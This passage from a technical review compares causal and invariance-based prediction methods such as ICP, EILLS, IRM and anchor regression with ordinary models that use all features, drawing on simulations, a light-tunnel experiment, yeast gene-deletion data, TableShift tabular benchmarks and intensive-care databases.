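A shortage of data can't be the only reason reweighting sometimes does worse than least squares. With 15,000 records and no averaging, the reweighting methods SRDO and DWR both predicted slightly worse than least squares, even though their coefficients were closer to the true ones. The absolute errors in the coefficients added up to 0.765 for least squares, 0.644 for SRDO and 0.614 for DWR.

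The missing product is a likely explanation. When features are normally distributed, an omitted term adds its average slope to each coefficient. The slope of S1 · S2 · S3 with respect to S1 is S2 · S3, which averages 0.9 when S2 and S3 have a correlation of 0.9. Before any selection of records, least squares therefore adds 0.9 to each of the three features' coefficients. Full decorrelation removes these additions, which brings the coefficients closer to the truth but worsens predictions on the test data, where the stable features are still correlated. SVI tries to leave the stable features correlated, so it can keep the additions that improve these predictions.

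### Finding causes with labelled environments

Simulations of invariance methods usually include features that are effects of the target, which the reweighting simulations leave out. Fan and colleagues tested EILLS on a system of 12 features, three of which are effects of the target. Three others are its causes, with coefficients of 3, 2 and −0.5, whose squares add up to 13.25. The squared error in the coefficients stayed at about 4 for pooled least squares, compared with about 0.1 for EILLS with 200 records in each environment. Refitting least squares on the features that EILLS selected gave slightly worse coefficients than EILLS did.

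Wu and colleagues varied the causal system as well as the sample size. They put the features and the target in a random order and made each variable a linear function of those before it, plus normal noise, so the features before the target were its causes and those after it were its effects. One environment had no interventions. In each of the others, they changed the mechanisms of some randomly chosen features, but never the target's. They used 50, 200 or 500 records per environment and generated 400 datasets for each combination of settings.

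The experiments used two measures of success. The exact discovery rate is the share of datasets in which a method selects all the causes and nothing else. Coverage is the share in which it selects no false causes. A method that always returns an empty list has perfect coverage, so coverage means little without the exact discovery rate.

With ten features, all the methods found the causes more often as the number of environments grew from 2 to 20. With 20 environments, Bayesian invariant prediction, ICP and EILLS all had exact discovery rates close to 1. Bayesian invariant prediction reached this level with the fewest environments, apart from a regression that was given the true causes. ICP had coverage near 1 throughout, but with few environments this was mostly because it selected no features. Ordinary regression and Causal Dantzig did worse. Causal Dantzig was at a disadvantage because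 it assumes that interventions only add something to a feature, and these interventions also changed the coefficients.

With 450 features, trying every set is impossible, so Wu and colleagues used the lasso to select ten features for ICP, EILLS, Causal Dantzig and the exact version of their own method, Bayesian invariant prediction. All four had exact discovery rates near zero, even with 40 environments. The lasso keeps the features that predict best, and effects of the target often predict it better than its causes do. Later tests cannot recover a cause that the lasso has dropped. The approximate version of Bayesian invariant prediction worked with all 450 features, and its exact discovery rate approached 1 as the number of environments grew.

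This approximate version multiplies a separate probability for each feature, so the probability of a whole set can be low even when each feature's probability is high. If the probability is 99.6% for each of 450 features, the probability of the whole set is 0.996⁴⁵⁰, or only about 16%. The set with the highest probability can still be the right one.

Zhang and colleagues first studied their mixed-integer method by itself, on systems of 20 variables with 2, 3, 5 or 10 environments. With more environments, it found exactly the right causes from far fewer records in each. They chose the penalty weights by leaving out one environment at a time and predicting the target there, which an analyst can do without knowing the causes. Many settings of the weights led to the right set.

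In the comparison mentioned earlier, in which coordinate descent outperformed other methods, the number of causes grew with the number of features, from 8 among 20 features to 20 among 40. Environments could differ in which features influenced which others, in the coefficients and in the noise, but not in the target's mechanism.

Part of this lead comes from how the comparison was set up. EILLS could search only 15 preselected features, and ICP and Bayesian invariant prediction only ten. With 30 features there were 12 causes, so ICP and Bayesian invariant prediction couldn't find them all. With 40 features, EILLS couldn't either. IRM, NegDRO and CoCo estimate coefficients without explicitly selecting features, so counting exactly recovered sets also puts them at a disadvantage.

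Even with these limits, ICP and EILLS each took more than ten seconds once Zhang and colleagues had to preselect features. Coordinate descent was the fastest method below 50 features, but took about as long as most competitors above 50. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the approximate Bayesian method took longer than the methods that examined only ten preselected features.

The two papers report different results for the exact version of Bayesian invariant prediction. Wu and colleagues found it close to perfect with ten features and 20 environments, whereas Zhang and colleagues found low recovery rates even for small numbers of features. Both studies used linear systems and left the target's mechanism unchanged, but they differed in the number of environments and in what the interventions changed. In each study, the authors' own method did best. A high recovery rate in one simulated system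 is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well in another.

Zhang and colleagues separately compared the tests for individual causes. They generated 200 systems with ten features, four or five of them causes, and 500 records per environment. Besides ICP, they included Wasserstein variance minimization. It tests each feature by looking for a prediction formula that omits that feature and has residuals with nearly the same distribution in every environment. All the tests avoided false causes in more than 95% of the systems, as intended. The mixed-integer tests found more true causes than the other two, took about as long as ICP and were much faster than Wasserstein variance minimization.

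In the earlier example where only X1 is certain to be a cause, Wasserstein variance minimization selected false causes more often than its 5% limit allows. ICP stayed within the limit and nearly always found X1, but it needed more data than the mixed-integer tests. The mixed-integer test that also compares residual means and products succeeded with the smallest samples.

### Why the two groups are hard to compare

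None of the reweighting studies above includes an invariance method among its competitors, and none of the invariance studies includes reweighting. Their simulations also suit different methods:

| | Reweighting simulations by Yu and colleagues | Invariance simulations by Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | One environment | 2 to 40 labelled environments |
| Misleading features | Linked to the target by selection of records | Effects of the target |
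| Linear model | Misses a product of three features | Correct for the causes |
| What changes | Only the distribution of the features | Mechanisms of the features, including effects of the target |
| Measure of success | Prediction error in new environments | Finding exactly the right features |

In the simulations by Wu and colleagues, all the relations are linear and all the noise is normal, as in the two-hospital example. If reweighting were applied to these data, it would probably keep the effects of the target, just as it kept the lab reading, so an invariance method should outperform it once the environments differ enough.

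In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, an invariance method couldn't be used without a second labelled environment, and even with one it might reject the right features. The missing product adds 0.9 to three of the coefficients when the correlations between stable features are 0.9, but would add only 0.5 if they were 0.5. Selecting records also changes how the stable features are distributed, so their linear coefficients can differ between environments even though the target's mechanism stays the same. A strict test for constant coefficients would then reject the true stable set, but SVI should do better here.

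These are predictions from theory, not measured results. In the simulation by He and colleagues mentioned earlier, random sample weighting combined with an invariance penalty had a lower average error than DWR or SRDO. This gives some evidence about the case of covariate shift, but it doesn't show what happens when effects of the target change.

### A light tunnel with known causes

Physical experiments can avoid part of this problem, because the researcher doesn't write the equations. Zhang and colleagues used a causal chamber, a computer-controlled device whose variables researchers can manipulate and measure. Their chamber was a light tunnel with an adjustable lamp, two rotating polarizing filters and several light sensors. The target was the infrared reading of one sensor. Five of the 11 other variables in the analysis are known causes of that reading: the red, green and blue settings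 of the lamp and the angles of the two filters.

The data came from one reference environment and 19 environments with different manipulations. Zhang and colleagues used 3 to 10 environments at a time, with 1,000 records in each, and repeated the analysis with 100 random choices of environments.

The experiments measured each method's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of selected features that are causes) and recall (the share of causes selected) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A method that selects three of the five causes and nothing else scores 0.75, while one that selects all five along with three features that aren't causes scores 0.77. Methods with similar F1 scores can make very different mistakes, so the number of false discoveries matters as well.

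As more environments became available, the coordinate-descent version of the mixed-integer method had the highest F1. EILLS had a similar or lower score and selected many more false causes. The mixed-integer test for individual causes selected fewer false causes than either, but missed more true ones. Its F1 was still higher than those of ICP, Causal Dantzig and Bayesian invariant prediction.

This is a harder test than the linear simulations because the effects of the filter angles are curved. The light that passes through two polarizing filters depends on the squared cosine of the angle between them. If one angle varies symmetrically around the other, the best straight line is flat and a linear method detects no effect. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried FAIR, an invariance method based on neural networks that can represent curved effects. FAIR didn't recover any of the causes, even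 after 10,000 optimization steps and more than 1,000 seconds. They suspect that the optimization failed.

The light tunnel is still much simpler than a hospital. The researchers chose and recorded every manipulation, left the target's mechanism unchanged and measured all five causes. The experiment shows that linear invariance methods can work despite some curvature, but it doesn't test them with an unmeasured confounder or with a sensor that works differently in each environment.

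### Gene deletions in yeast

Gene-deletion experiments are closer to ordinary scientific use. Researchers measured the activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 262 samples without a deletion and in 1,479 samples that each lacked a different gene. Peters and colleagues used such data to test ICP, and Wu and colleagues later used them to test Bayesian invariant prediction. One gene at a time was the target, and the other 6,169 were the features.

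If a gene is a cause of the target, deleting it should change the target's activity. Wu and colleagues checked this on deletions that the methods had not seen:

1. Divide the deletion samples into five blocks and set one aside.
2. Treat the samples without deletions as one environment and the other four blocks as a second. Leave out any sample in which the target gene itself is missing.
3. Select features for the target.
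4. When a selected gene is one of those deleted in the fifth block, check whether its deletion changed the target's activity significantly.
5. Repeat with each block set aside in turn, and with every gene as the target.

Step 2 merges more than a thousand different interventions into one environment. Each deletion has only one sample, so no method could estimate a separate regression for it. But merging hides differences between the deletions that could have ruled out false causes.

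A deletion can change the target through a chain of other genes, so a successful prediction confirms that the selected gene affects the target, but not that it does so directly. The check also relies on a single sample for each deletion. With about nine million pairs of a deleted gene and a possible target, a method that selects enough genes will sometimes be right by chance, so precision is more informative than the number of successes.

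Wu and colleagues report that the approximate version of their method, which used all the features, had high precision and moderate recall. The other invariance methods again relied on ten genes preselected by the lasso, and most of them either selected very few genes or were often wrong. This agrees with the 450-feature simulation, where preselection caused most of the failures. The method's predictions also largely matched the ten most stable findings of a 2016 study of gene perturbations. That study addressed the same prediction problem in yeast, so the match shows that two methods agree but does not confirm the predictions with a new experiment.

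## Causal features against all features on public data

Even when the causes in a public dataset are unknown, researchers can test whether causal methods or causal features improve out-of-domain accuracy, which is accuracy in an environment not used for training.

Two older benchmarks compared training methods in this way. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which covers seven image datasets, nine algorithms and three rules for choosing a model's settings. Ordinary training on the pooled data, when carefully implemented, did as well as the best specialized methods. TableShift (Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt, 2023), which contains 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks on tables such as hospital records and census data, led to a similar conclusion. Nastl and Hardt used mostly the same tables as TableShift to test features rather than algorithms.

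### Sixteen tasks, sorted by hand

Nastl and Hardt took 14 tasks from TableShift and added two, on poverty and health care use. They read the research on each target and sorted the features into causal, arguably causal and anti-causal groups. They called a feature causal or anti-causal only if the direction of the effect was almost certain and the reverse was hard to argue. The arguably causal group contains the causal features, plus any that may both affect the target and be affected by it, and any whose effect on the target is plausible but uncertain.

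Some features belong to none of these groups, such as the year of a survey. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Test environment | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Voting | The US South | 54 | 36 | 8 | – |
| Diabetes | Racial groups not in the training data | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
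| Hypertension | Overweight and obese people | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Death in hospital | Patients insured by Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | – |

The causal sets are deliberately strict. The set for income contains only age, sex, race and place of birth. Education and occupation count as only arguably causal, because money also pays for tuition and other income can influence a person's choice of work.

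For each feature set, Nastl and Hardt trained 12 kinds of model, or 23 in the eight tasks with enough data from at least two training environments. These included boosted decision trees, neural networks, methods designed for robustness, and five causal methods, among them IRM and REx. They tried 50 settings of each and selected the one with the highest accuracy on held-out records from the training environments. The main results required about 42,000 models. They then discarded any selected model that another with the same features beat on accuracy both in and out of domain. This last step uses the test results, so it slightly inflates the reported accuracy of every feature set.

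### More features, better accuracy

In all 16 tasks, models using all features had the best accuracy both in and out of domain, up to the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features also did at least as well as those using only the causal features in every task. In seven tasks, models using only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

Higher accuracy with all features is unsurprising in the training environments, since a flexible model with enough data can ignore a useless feature. But in seven tasks, accuracy also fell significantly less in a new environment with all features than with causal features, which were supposed to reduce that fall. Accuracy fell less with causal features only for deaths in hospital, where the model predicted the more common answer for everyone. In 15 tasks, accuracy fell about as much with all features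 as with the arguably causal ones.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Used alone, these features predicted no better in the training environments than always guessing the more common answer, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved out-of-domain accuracy in all five.

The two-hospital example shows how a feature can be unreliable alone but useful in combination. At a new hospital where X1, the cause, and the lab's noise both have variance 2, Hospital A's formula using only the lab reading has an error of 1.22, compared with 1 for X1 alone. Hospital A's formula using both features has an error of 0.75.

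Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, mostly to see whether misclassifying a few features as causal or non-causal could explain the results. They removed each causal feature in turn, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random feature subsets in each of 14 tasks. Subsets clearly beat the full set only in ASSISTments, where the model predicts whether a pupil will answer a question correctly. All the better subsets left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding. The mix of skills differs greatly between the training and test schools. But the skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so this exception doesn't favour causal features either.

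The random subsets are weaker evidence than they appear. The income task has 23 features and therefore about 8.4 million possible subsets, so the 500 sampled are about one in 17,000. The 16 tasks also come from only 11 data sources, and four of the tasks use the same census survey.

### IRM, REx and ICP on the same tables

In the eight tasks where Nastl and Hardt could use causal methods, none improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. The causal methods' accuracy usually fell between that of standard models trained on the causal features and that of standard models trained on the arguably causal features. IRM was statistically indistinguishable from one of these two baselines in three tasks, and REx in four. IRM and REx may have found something like the hand-picked causes, or they may have predicted poorly.

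Reddy and colleagues later tested five methods on eight TableShift datasets, with the features sorted the same way. The table gives average out-of-domain accuracy in percent. XGBoost is a widely used form of boosted decision trees, and group DRO minimizes the error in the worst training environment.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
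| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| REx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Here the arguably causal features did slightly better than the full set for three of the five methods, so the advantage of using all features depends partly on the model. The strict causal set did worst for all five. The low scores of IRM and REx need some caution because the scores are averages over five random settings without tuning, and a badly chosen penalty can make either method perform poorly.

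Tuning is a separate problem, because Nastl and Hardt chose settings by accuracy in the training environments, as an analyst without data from the new environment might. In the two-hospital example, pooled least squares predicts better than X1 alone in both known hospitals. Tuning on those hospitals alone will therefore select a weak invariance penalty or none, even if the next hospital has a terrible lab.

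A shortage of environments adds to the difficulty. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the guarantees for invariance methods typically require many or very diverse training environments. With only a few, an analyst can't check whether the learned features are invariant. A penalty may also make a model discard information about the causes, and no later step can restore it. Combining several models, for example by averaging their weights, tends to preserve more of this information. The paper reports that such combinations have clearly outperformed ordinary training, but most invariance methods have not.

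ICP was applicable to six of the tasks. It rejected every feature set in four of them and found no causes for voting. For unemployment, it selected a person's relationship to the head of the household and whether the person had worked in the previous week. Nastl and Hardt classify the second as an effect of unemployment, so by their labels ICP made an error that its guarantee is meant to prevent. The assumptions behind that guarantee are doubtful in census data. Large samples also let the test detect tiny departures from a linear model with constant coefficients, and the income data given to ICP had more than 120,000 records.

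### Newer models and benchmarks

Since 2025, researchers have also tested tabular foundation models on shifted data. These neural networks are trained in advance on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. They take a new training table as input and predict further records without retraining. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine of them on three TableShift datasets. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. It typically fell in the new environment, by 0.003 to 0.060. As with older models, those that did better in domain also tended to do better out of domain, but not always. For example, the two versions of TabICL were average in domain at predicting home loan repayment but had the best results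 out of domain.

*LimiX* (2025), which introduced one of the nine models, had reported that its model beat all those it was compared with on ten TableShift datasets, both in and out of domain. The paper suggested that training on data from artificial causal systems might have taught the model robust relations. But Loza and colleagues found that LimiX did worse out of domain than most of the other models on the two datasets where they could run it. It is therefore unclear whether the causal training data helps.

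*Beyond IID* (2026), a larger benchmark of 142 datasets, suggests that new groups remain difficult for these models. Some of its tests put all records from a given hospital or country in either the training data or the test data. Foundation models did best on small datasets with random test records, while tuned decision trees and conventional neural networks did better on new groups and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. These were the only two properties that significantly affected the foundation models' rank once the analysis controlled for the others. The choice of model therefore still matters when all features are used.

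These studies compare models rather than causal and non-causal features. *CAFE* (2026) comes closer to testing causal knowledge. Its method estimates a rough causal graph and uses it to guide how it builds new features from existing ones. On census data, the method kept 91.4% to 95.2% of its original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three shifts, a competing method that builds features from correlations did worse than the raw features. The result supports using causal knowledge to guide feature construction, but CAFE doesn't restrict a model to the target's causes, so it doesn't contradict Nastl and Hardt.

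### When environments share one best predictor

Nastl and Hardt offered a simple explanation for their results. If environments are only different weightings of the same population, the best predictor in one is the best in all, so an analyst should approximate it using every available feature.

This holds under covariate shift, where the weights depend only on the features. But suppose 70% of patients with a certain record are ill, and a new hospital sees a third as many of the ill patients and the same number of healthy ones. The share who are ill then falls to 44%, and the best prediction changes. Comparisons of populations such as US states usually attribute most of the lost accuracy to changes in the target given the features, so covariate shift can't be the whole explanation.

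These benchmarks measure accuracy, which depends only on whether the predicted probability is above or below 50%. Some unstable features may therefore do less damage here than they would if users needed accurate probabilities. If the share of ill patients falls from 70% to 60%, the relation has changed, but the best yes-or-no prediction is still "ill". An old model loses accuracy, but no other model could do better for those patients. Squared error, the measure in the two-hospital example, would penalize the outdated probability.

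Causal effects can also vary from place to place. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved pupils' results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. If the coefficients of true causes change, dropping the other features loses information without making the model stable.

### Features that stand in for hidden confounders

Reddy and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of extra features to the information they carry about unmeasured variables. The features that mattered in Nastl and Hardt's study fit this explanation. They removed non-causal features one at a time, and accuracy fell noticeably when they dropped a person's relationship to the head of the household from the food stamp and income tasks, political opinions from the voting task, or the hospital from the sepsis task. Each of these may reflect social or medical circumstances that the dataset doesn't record,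 though none is an obvious cause of its target.

A small extension of the earlier confounding example shows the mechanism. Let X = U + noise and Y = X + U + noise, where the unmeasured U and all noise terms have variance 1 and average 0. Now add proxies, each equal to U plus its own noise of variance 1. A proxy has no effect on Y. With k proxies, least squares estimates U as the sum of X and the proxies, divided by k + 2. If the average of U rises by t in a new environment, the error becomes

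1 + 1/(k + 2) + t²/(k + 2)².

| Formula | Error if U is unchanged | Error if the average of U rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| X with its true effect, 1 | 2.00 | 11.00 |
| Least squares on X | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Least squares on X and one proxy | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Least squares on X and eight proxies | 1.10 | 1.19 |

The proxies improve both accuracy and stability, even though X is the only measured cause, but only if they respond to U in the same way in every environment. A proxy whose readings drift would cause the same problem as the lab reading.

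Reddy and colleagues argue the general case using mutual information. Write I(X; Y) for the information that the features X carry about the target Y, and I(X; Y | E) for the average information they carry within an environment E. For a prediction Ŷ based on X,

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(X; Y | E) − I(X; Y | Ŷ) + ½ · [I(X; E) − I(X; E | Y) + I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | X)].

The first term is the information available within environments. The second is the information about the target that the prediction does not use. The bracket contains four kinds of shift between environments. Reddy and colleagues claim that the bracket is zero if a hidden confounder affects both X and Y and the features are either all causes or all effects of the target. A model should then learn as much as it can within each environment, including relations specific to that environment, and invariance itself gives no benefit.

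The formula is correct, but the claim about the bracket isn't always true. Suppose U is so much higher in one of two equally common environments that either X or Y alone reveals the environment. Then I(X; E) and I(Y; E) are both 1 bit, the other two terms are zero, and half the bracket is 1 bit. Reddy and colleagues estimated a value close to zero in many of the real datasets, so the conclusion may still be a useful approximation there.

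Their evidence that hidden confounding is common is also weaker than it looks. They took finding all four kinds of shift in all eight datasets as a sign of confounding, but the two-hospital example has the same four shifts without any confounder. Seven of their eight estimates of I(Y; E | X), the change in the target given the features, are between 1.88 and 2.13. These must be too high, because a yes-or-no target can't carry more than 1 bit of information. Their examples of possible confounders came from the language model GPT-4o and include state economic policies that affect both household income and the receipt of food stamps.

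The simulations are more convincing because Reddy and colleagues knew the confounder. As they added proxies for it, prediction error fell, the features carried more information within each environment, and the relation between features and target changed less between environments. In their earlier example, where pooled regression gave a slope of the wrong sign, adding summaries of X in each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, was enough to correct the sign. An analyst can compute these summaries for a new environment before knowing any target values there. Adding a proxy for the confounder improved the predictions further.

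### Did the causal sets contain the causes?

The theory behind causal features applies to the complete set of causal parents. A strict set that leaves some out can be unstable, as in the earlier four-feature example, where {X1} was not invariant without the other parent, X3. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge this risk, and it seems large in some tasks. Four background characteristics can't be all the direct causes of a person's income, and five features out of 7,491 can't be all the causes of death in intensive care. The strict sets' poor results are therefore weak evidence about how a complete set would perform.

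The arguably causal sets partly address this objection because they include most plausible parents, and they also did not beat the full set in Nastl and Hardt's results. But they may contain effects of the target, and no set can include unmeasured causes. The checks for wrong labels changed one feature at a time, so they can't rule out errors that matter only in combination.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), a reply to Nastl and Hardt, tested whether each feature's relation to the target held across environments. Several features labeled causal failed this test, while some non-causal features passed. A model with all features can use the stable non-causal ones, so it is expected to have an advantage. The paper concludes that Nastl and Hardt's study shows a failure of the assumptions behind causal prediction, and doesn't test what happens when they hold.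 Nastl and Hardt largely agree. They say their results don't contradict the theory but make its assumptions look unrealistic for such tables. The practical lesson is to check each feature's stability instead of relying on its causal label. The stable blanket of Pfister and colleagues follows the same principle by keeping effects of the target that no environment disturbs.

### Benchmarks without severe shifts

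Another defence of causal features is that the benchmarks may be too easy. On many of them, models that are more accurate in domain are also more accurate out of domain, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If a feature predicted well in training but misled models in the test environment, the models that relied on it most should do better in training and worse in the test environment. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that a test is useful only if non-causal correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new environment. The two-hospital example fits this condition, since X1 alone beats pooled least squares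 only when the new lab's noise variance exceeds 6.

Nastl and Hardt found similar results in simulations. They generated causes, effects and other correlated features, some with hidden confounders, and then shifted one part of the system at a time by amounts from 0 to 10. Using all features gave the best out-of-domain accuracy except when the anti-causal features alone shifted by a large amount.

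This defence explains the results, but it doesn't show that causal features would help in practice. If researchers accept only benchmarks in which non-causal features fail, causal features are almost guaranteed to do better. The TableShift environments are real regions, schools and patient groups, and users face the kinds of shift that occur between them. Nastl and Hardt say it is up to advocates of causal methods to find real datasets where these methods succeed. They name two image datasets, one of wild animals and one of urban and non-urban scenes, where other researchers had reported promising results.

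### Average and worst-case accuracy

The guarantee for causal coefficients concerns the largest error over many possible environments, whereas Nastl and Hardt report average accuracy over the test records. A model can do well on average and still fail badly for some people. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives both average and worst-case accuracy for data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. (TabPFN is one of the tabular foundation models.)

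| Model | Same state: average | Same state: worst case | New state: average | New state: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 79.6 | 66.8 | 78.2 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 79.8 | 67.1 | 78.3 | 64.3 |
| TabPFN with the stronger version of the paper's method | 79.9 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 76.9 |

Moving to a new state lowers TabPFN's average accuracy by only about 1.5 points, but its worst-case accuracy is about 13 points below the average even in the same state. The newer TabPFN-3.5 has almost the same gap. Adapting the model closed most of the gap without lowering average accuracy, so a large gap alone is not a reason to drop non-causal features.

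Averages can also hide exceptions to accuracy on the line. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test data of widely used benchmarks for groups of similar examples on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did not perform better. They found such groups in benchmarks where the overall correlation was strongly positive. Because they searched specifically for these failures, their results don't show how often a user would encounter them.

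### Asthma and pneumonia

Nastl and Hardt themselves describe a case in which ordinary prediction could be dangerous. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues used records from 78 hospitals in 23 US states to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues pointed out that hospitals routinely sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where aggressive treatment made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. A model trained on these records would therefore predict a low risk of death for patients with asthma, and doctors relying on it could send them home without the treatment that had protected earlier patients.

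More hospital data would not reveal the mistake, because the model's predictions are correct for patients who receive hospital care. A benchmark that trains the model at one hospital and tests it at another would not reveal it either, if both treat asthma the same way. The relation between asthma and the outcome changes only when someone uses the prediction to change the treatment.

Choosing only causal features would not solve the problem either. Asthma affects the risk of death, partly through the illness and partly through the care doctors give in response. If the table doesn't record that care, asthma counts as a direct cause, but its coefficient changes sign when the care is absent. A safe model would have to estimate the risk under each treatment separately, which requires data on who received which treatment and why.

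## Hospital and other field data

Intensive care units differ in their patients, equipment and treatment habits, so they are a natural setting for testing whether invariance helps. Londschien and colleagues combined nine databases from three continents, with 400,000 patients and about 10 million observations. They tested whether anchor regression, which penalizes the mean residual in each environment, predicts better than ordinary regression in hospitals outside the training data.

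Drugs that raise blood pressure work in much the same way everywhere. But doctors give them to very ill patients, so receiving them is associated with death, and the strength of that association depends on local prescribing habits.

The study covered four predictions:

- the level of lactate in the blood 4 hours ahead (a high level can mean that tissues lack oxygen)
- the level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, 24 hours ahead
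- whether circulatory failure will begin within 8 hours
- whether acute kidney injury will begin within 48 hours.

Of the six core databases, one covers 207 US hospitals, two come from the same Boston hospital in different years, and the other three come from Amsterdam, Salzburg and Switzerland. When one of the six was the target, the other five supplied the training data, so the training data for a Boston target included data from the same hospital. The main experiments used three very different databases only for evaluation. These come from 12 hospitals around Chicago with sparser records, a children's hospital in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, and a hospital in Zigong, China, whose data include only patients with a suspected infection.

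### Anchor boosting

Linear formulas may miss how clinical measurements interact, so Londschien and colleagues also developed anchor boosting, which uses decision trees instead:

1. Start by predicting the average target for everyone.
2. For each record, add its residual to γ − 1 times the mean residual in its database, where γ is the penalty.
3. Fit a small decision tree to these sums, using the patients' features.
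4. Set the tree's output values to those that minimize the anchor regression objective, multiply them by 0.1, and add them to the model.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, which the main experiments did 1,000 times.

Suppose γ = 5 and the predictions for one database are 0.1 too low on average. A record whose prediction is 0.2 too high has a residual of −0.2, which step 2 changes to −0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.2. The next tree therefore tends to raise that prediction further, because the adjustment for the database's average error outweighs the record's own residual.

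Anchor regression's worst-case guarantee doesn't extend to trees. But trees have an advantage with unusual patients, since their predictions level off outside the range of the training data, while a linear formula can give extreme values.

### Gains by hospital

The table compares the anchor methods with the same models at γ = 1, where they are ordinary regression or boosting. The measure for kidney injury is the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events.

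| Prediction | Model | Target database | Approximate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | Boosting | 207 US hospitals, Switzerland, earlier Boston, Chicago | 1% lower squared error |
| Creatinine | Boosting | Zhejiang children's hospital | 3% lower squared error |
| Creatinine | Linear | Salzburg, Zigong, Zhejiang | 1–3% lower squared error |
| Kidney injury | Boosting | Some of the databases | 1% larger area |
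| Kidney injury | Boosting | Zhejiang children's hospital | 4% larger area |

For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty also helped in some databases, often the three very different ones. The pattern is uneven, however. In the creatinine results, the penalty clearly helped in Salzburg and Zigong only with the linear model, and in Switzerland and Chicago only with boosting. In Amsterdam and the later Boston database, it did not clearly help with either model.

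These gains occur at favourable values of γ, which an analyst could identify only by knowing the outcomes in the target hospital. An analyst choosing γ in advance should expect smaller gains.

To judge whether a 1% reduction in error matters, Londschien and colleagues asked how many local patients a model trained only on local data would need to predict equally well. Extra patients eventually improve a model very slowly. If going from 1,000 to 2,000 patients lowers the error by only 1%, a penalty that lowers it by the same amount helps as much as 1,000 extra patients. By this measure, the best penalty roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match the outside model, both with boosting for the earlier Boston database and with the linear model for the 207 US hospitals, Salzburg and Zigong.

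Londschien and colleagues conclude that the gains are largest in the hospitals that differ most from the training data. The children's hospital data support this when the gain is measured as a percentage of the error, but much less when it is measured in numbers of patients. Data from fewer than 100 local children were enough to match the outside model, even when that model used the penalty.

### Choosing the penalty without the target

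Londschien and colleagues chose γ by leaving out one core database at a time, training on the others, and averaging the errors on the databases left out. This usually gave a value between 1 and 4. They consider such values reasonable for the core hospitals but too small for the three very different ones. The core databases resemble one another, so testing on them is unlikely to favor a γ large enough for a children's hospital.

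Some hospitals have patients whose condition is hard to predict with any formula. Minimizing the largest error instead of the average would let these hospitals dominate the choice, even if their data had hardly shifted.

An analyst who expects future shifts three times as large as those in training can't simply set γ to 9 either, because the best γ also depended on the linear models' ordinary penalty on large coefficients. Each tenfold increase in that penalty made the best γ about ten times smaller. Londschien and colleagues know of no explanation for this.

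### When the assumptions fail

The original theory of anchor regression assumes equal noise in every environment. The intensive care data clearly violate this, since errors differed far more between hospitals than between values of γ. *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* (Londschien, 2026) proved that the worst-case guarantee holds anyway, as long as the noise is uncorrelated with the anchor. But the guarantee then limits the error for a hospital with average noise. If half the training hospitals have a noise variance of 1 and half have 3, and the guarantee limits the error to 2.5, of which 2 is average noise, the error in one of the noisier hospitals could reach 3.5.

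The same paper deals with rare but large shifts. Suppose nine out of ten environments shift one feature by 1 unit, up or down, and the tenth shifts a second feature by 3 units. The average squared shift is 0.9 for both features, so anchor regression treats them alike. Covering the rare shift requires γ = 10, which also guards against shifts of 3 in the first feature and so reduces accuracy in the common environments. Londschien replaces the average of the squared mean residuals with their average over the worst tenth of environments. With γ = 1, this covers a shift of 1 in the first feature and 3 in the second. The paper illustrates the method with New York taxi data, so its value for hospitals is unknown.

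Another assumption is that neither the features nor the target influence the anchor. Londschien and colleagues deliberately broke it by using diagnosis codes as the anchor. Hospitals usually assign these codes at the end of a stay, so the codes depend on what happened to the patient. When linear models predicted lactate, the penalty could still lower the error in Salzburg, Chicago and Zhejiang. It also lowered the error when each patient counted as a separate environment.

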